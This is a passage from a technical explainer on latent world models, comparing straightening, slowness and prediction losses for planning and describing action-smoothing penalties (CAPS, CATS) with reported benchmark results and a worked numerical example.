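Real encoders and predictors are nonlinear, and the theorem doesn't cover them. The simple form of the bound also requires as many action dimensions as features. With fewer action dimensions, the bound applies only to the directions the actions can influence, and it needs further assumptions about how strong that influence is.

The loss doesn't measure ε directly either. If the representation moves at a constant speed and the action stays the same, a cosine of $C$ between successive steps guarantees only that $A - I$ stretches the direction of travel by at most $\sqrt{2(1-C)}$, which is still 0.32 for a cosine of 0.95. $A - I$ could stretch directions that never appear in the recordings by more, so the guarantee depends on varied data.

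The loss is also in tension with the theorem's ideal case. If *A* is the identity, each step is $Ba_t$, so the action determines its direction. A robot that drives east and then north should therefore turn sharply in the representation, but straightening penalises that turn.

Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, address this by matching the angles between steps to the angles between actions:

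$$L_{\text{CGS}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{t\neq s}\left[\cos(v_t, v_s) - \cos(a_t, a_s)\right]^2$$

The sum runs over pairs of steps in a short window of *N* steps. Two actions in the same direction should now produce parallel steps, and two actions at right angles should produce a right-angle turn. In four environments, this loss raised success by up to 20 percentage points over LeWM and up to 12.6 points over LeWM with ordinary straightening, both with planners that tried 128 action sequences per update. The loss suits environments where an action has a similar effect everywhere, unlike block pushing, where the effect depends on whether the pusher is touching the block.

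### Planning gains, and a task that straightening can ruin

Wang and colleagues tested straightening in three navigation environments and Push-T. The table gives success rates, in per cent, when the agent carried out a whole plan without new observations. In each case, the planner used gradient descent and the goal was at most 25 steps away.

| Environment | Frozen DINOv2 features | Trained features | Trained features with straightening |
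|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with a door | 53 | 80 | 91 |
| U-shaped maze | 35 | 44 | 94 |
| Medium maze | 41 | 72 | 83 |
| Push-T | 56 | 70 | 77 |

The fair comparison is between the last two columns, because training the small network on top of DINOv2 helped on its own. Straightening helped most in the U-shaped maze and least in Push-T, where the gain was about 7 percentage points. That is only slightly more than the standard deviation of 6 points between sets of test episodes with straightening.

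In the mazes, distances in the straightened representation closely followed the number of steps to the goal. In one maze, touching the right-hand wall sends the agent to the left side, and in one example the planner used this shortcut. But straight-line distance is the same in both directions, so irreversible moves remain a problem, as they were for ALPS.

When the goal was 50 steps away and the agent replanned along the way, straightening raised success in the medium maze from 72% to 88%. In Push-T, success was 27% without straightening and 24% with it. The benefit also depended on the planner. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) needs no gradients and, like ALPS, samples many action sequences and searches around the best ones. With CEM, straightening raised success in the U-shaped maze from 75% to 94%, but in the medium maze success fell from 93% to 87%.

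The weight of the loss matters even more. Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, added straightening to LeWM at ten different weights and planned with CEM. The table shows average success in per cent over three training runs:

| Weight | Two rooms | Reacher (two-joint arm) | Cube | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 82 | 77 | 95 |
| 0.005 | 91 | 88 | 77 | 93 |
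| 0.05 | 94 | 83 | 79 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 84 | 87 | 21 |

The weight that worked best in the two rooms and in Cube ruined planning in Push-T. Like slowness, the loss can erase differences that the planner needs. Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly the predicted next representation responded to small changes in the action. In Push-T, at a weight of 0.1, the average squared response fell by 52% and success was 55%.

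But the response fell by 83% in Cube at a weight of 0.5, where planning improved, so a weaker response isn't always harmful. Straightening generally brought predicted futures closer together but preserved more of the differences along the direction of the goal. A planner can still rank its options if those differences remain.

Wang and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 in Push-T without this damage. In their main experiments, a separate network first summarised the features, and the loss straightened only the summary's path. The planner still used the original features, whose paths could remain curved.

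### Straight paths without a temporal penalty

LeWM's paths become fairly straight even without a straightening loss. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tracked this during training on Push-T and compared LeWM with PLDM, which has an explicit slowness penalty. LeWM's paths ended up considerably straighter, and its planning success rate was 96%, compared with 78% for PLDM.

Slowness does not guarantee straightness. A representation that jitters back and forth by tiny amounts has a low slowness penalty but a very crooked path. A fast, steady movement has a high penalty even though its path is perfectly straight.

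Maes and colleagues suggest that straight paths emerge because SIGReg constrains the representations at each time step separately and does not constrain their order. The prediction loss can then favour paths that are easy to predict. Wang and colleagues also saw paths straighten when they trained on prediction alone, and they give a similar explanation.

The comparison between PLDM and LeWM doesn't show that the slowness penalty harmed PLDM. The two models prevent collapse differently, and the best PLDM settings the researchers found gave slowness a weight of only 0.2, compared with 18 for variance. They chose these settings on Push-T and used them in every environment. PLDM also planned better than LeWM in the simple two-room task.

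Other comparisons differ on how much straightness matters. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) presents a variant of LeWM that applies SIGReg to smaller groups of features, and links its planning gains to straighter paths. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), however, LeWM had the straightest paths in the Cube task but planned less well than models with more curved paths. LeWM's representation also changed in far fewer directions, and a path can easily be straight if the representation leaves out most of the ways the scene can change.

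### Smoothing the actions

A robot whose motor commands flicker from step to step wastes energy and wears out its joints. CAPS, a method from 2021, adds two penalties to the policy's loss. Its temporal penalty is

$$L_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\mu(s_t) - \mu(s_{t+1})\|^2\right]$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action in state *s*. Its spatial penalty compares the actions for a state and a slightly altered copy. Neither penalty acts directly on the representation, which can change as fast as it likes if the action stays similar.

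Researchers had assumed that the temporal penalty couldn't protect a policy from sensor noise, because it compares only states that follow one another. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that it has a wider effect. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both of their actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. Let $L_S$ be the average squared difference between the actions in two states drawn independently from those that lead to the same next state. Then

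$$L_S \leq 2L_T$$

Suppose a robot in a corridor has to stop at the middle cell. It moves right (+1) from the cell on the left, left (−1) from the cell on the right, and stays still (0) in the middle. If it arrives equally often from both sides, the temporal penalty for these arrivals is 1. Two random arrivals come from the same side half the time, when their actions are identical, and from opposite sides half the time, when the squared difference between their actions is 4. The average squared difference is 2, which is exactly the limit. The example also shows the danger, because the robot needs to take opposite actions from the two sides.

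The proof works for any function of the state, so it also applies to a slowness penalty if we replace μ with the encoder. Slowness therefore pulls together the representations of states that share a successor, even if those states never follow one another. This is often useful for estimating values, because if two states always lead to the same next state, their values differ only by their immediate rewards.

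The study's own method, CATS, uses only the temporal penalty and raises its weight steadily during training. The researchers tested it on five simulated control tasks with two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and ten training runs each. They measured oscillation by the amount of high-frequency movement in the actions. On average, CATS reduced it by 63%. The table shows the return for three of the tasks with PPO, followed by the oscillation score in brackets:

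| Task | PPO alone | CAPS | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,411 (1.46) | 1,873 (1.22) | 2,973 (0.13) |
| Hopper | 2,658 (1.16) | 2,440 (0.47) | 3,002 (0.22) |
| Walker | 3,510 (1.68) | 3,626 (0.51) | 4,071 (0.41) |

Returns varied widely between runs, so except for the Ant results, the table is better evidence that smoothing did no harm than that it improved performance. When smoothing was strong, the temporal penalty preserved much more return than the other penalty at the same level of smoothness. Raising the weight gradually gave higher returns than a fixed weight in five of six comparisons.

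CATS also made policies less sensitive to noise. With random errors of up to half a standard deviation in every measurement, SAC's return on Hopper was 1,846 with CATS and 1,114 without it. CATS protected SAC less against noise in a lunar landing task, perhaps because nearby states there share fewer successors.

Finally, the researchers moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm without further training. The arm had to stay within 10 centimetres of a target for one second. PPO succeeded on 8% of 36 targets, CAPS on 50% and CATS on 72%. When the task was to place a cube, the success rates were 40%, 60% and 50% respectively. Each method had only ten attempts at this, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Smooth actions can help a policy cope with a new environment when the problem is noise or oscillation, but they wouldn't help an encoder that fails to recognise a repainted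 room. The study didn't test a slowness penalty.

### One path, three scores

Suppose a robot's representation is its position in metres. The robot drives east from (0, 0) to (3, 0), then north to (3, 1) and (3, 2). On the last step it gets a command to drive two metres, but its wheels slip and it covers only one. The predictor adds the commanded movement to the current position.

| Step | Command | Actual movement | Slowness penalty | Prediction loss | Straightening loss |
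|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 east | 3 east | 9 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 1 north | 1 north | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 north | 1 north | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 3.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The slowness loss is highest on the long drive, even though the drive went exactly as planned. The straightening loss is highest on the deliberate turn, and the prediction loss is highest on the slip.

The losses also respond differently when the encoder changes. Halving both coordinates cuts the slowness and prediction losses to a quarter but leaves the straightening loss at 0.50. If the encoder instead outputs only the sum of the two coordinates, the points become 0, 3, 4 and 5. The slowness and prediction losses stay the same and the straightening loss drops to zero, but the encoder now gives the same output for a place three metres east of the robot's starting point and one three metres north.
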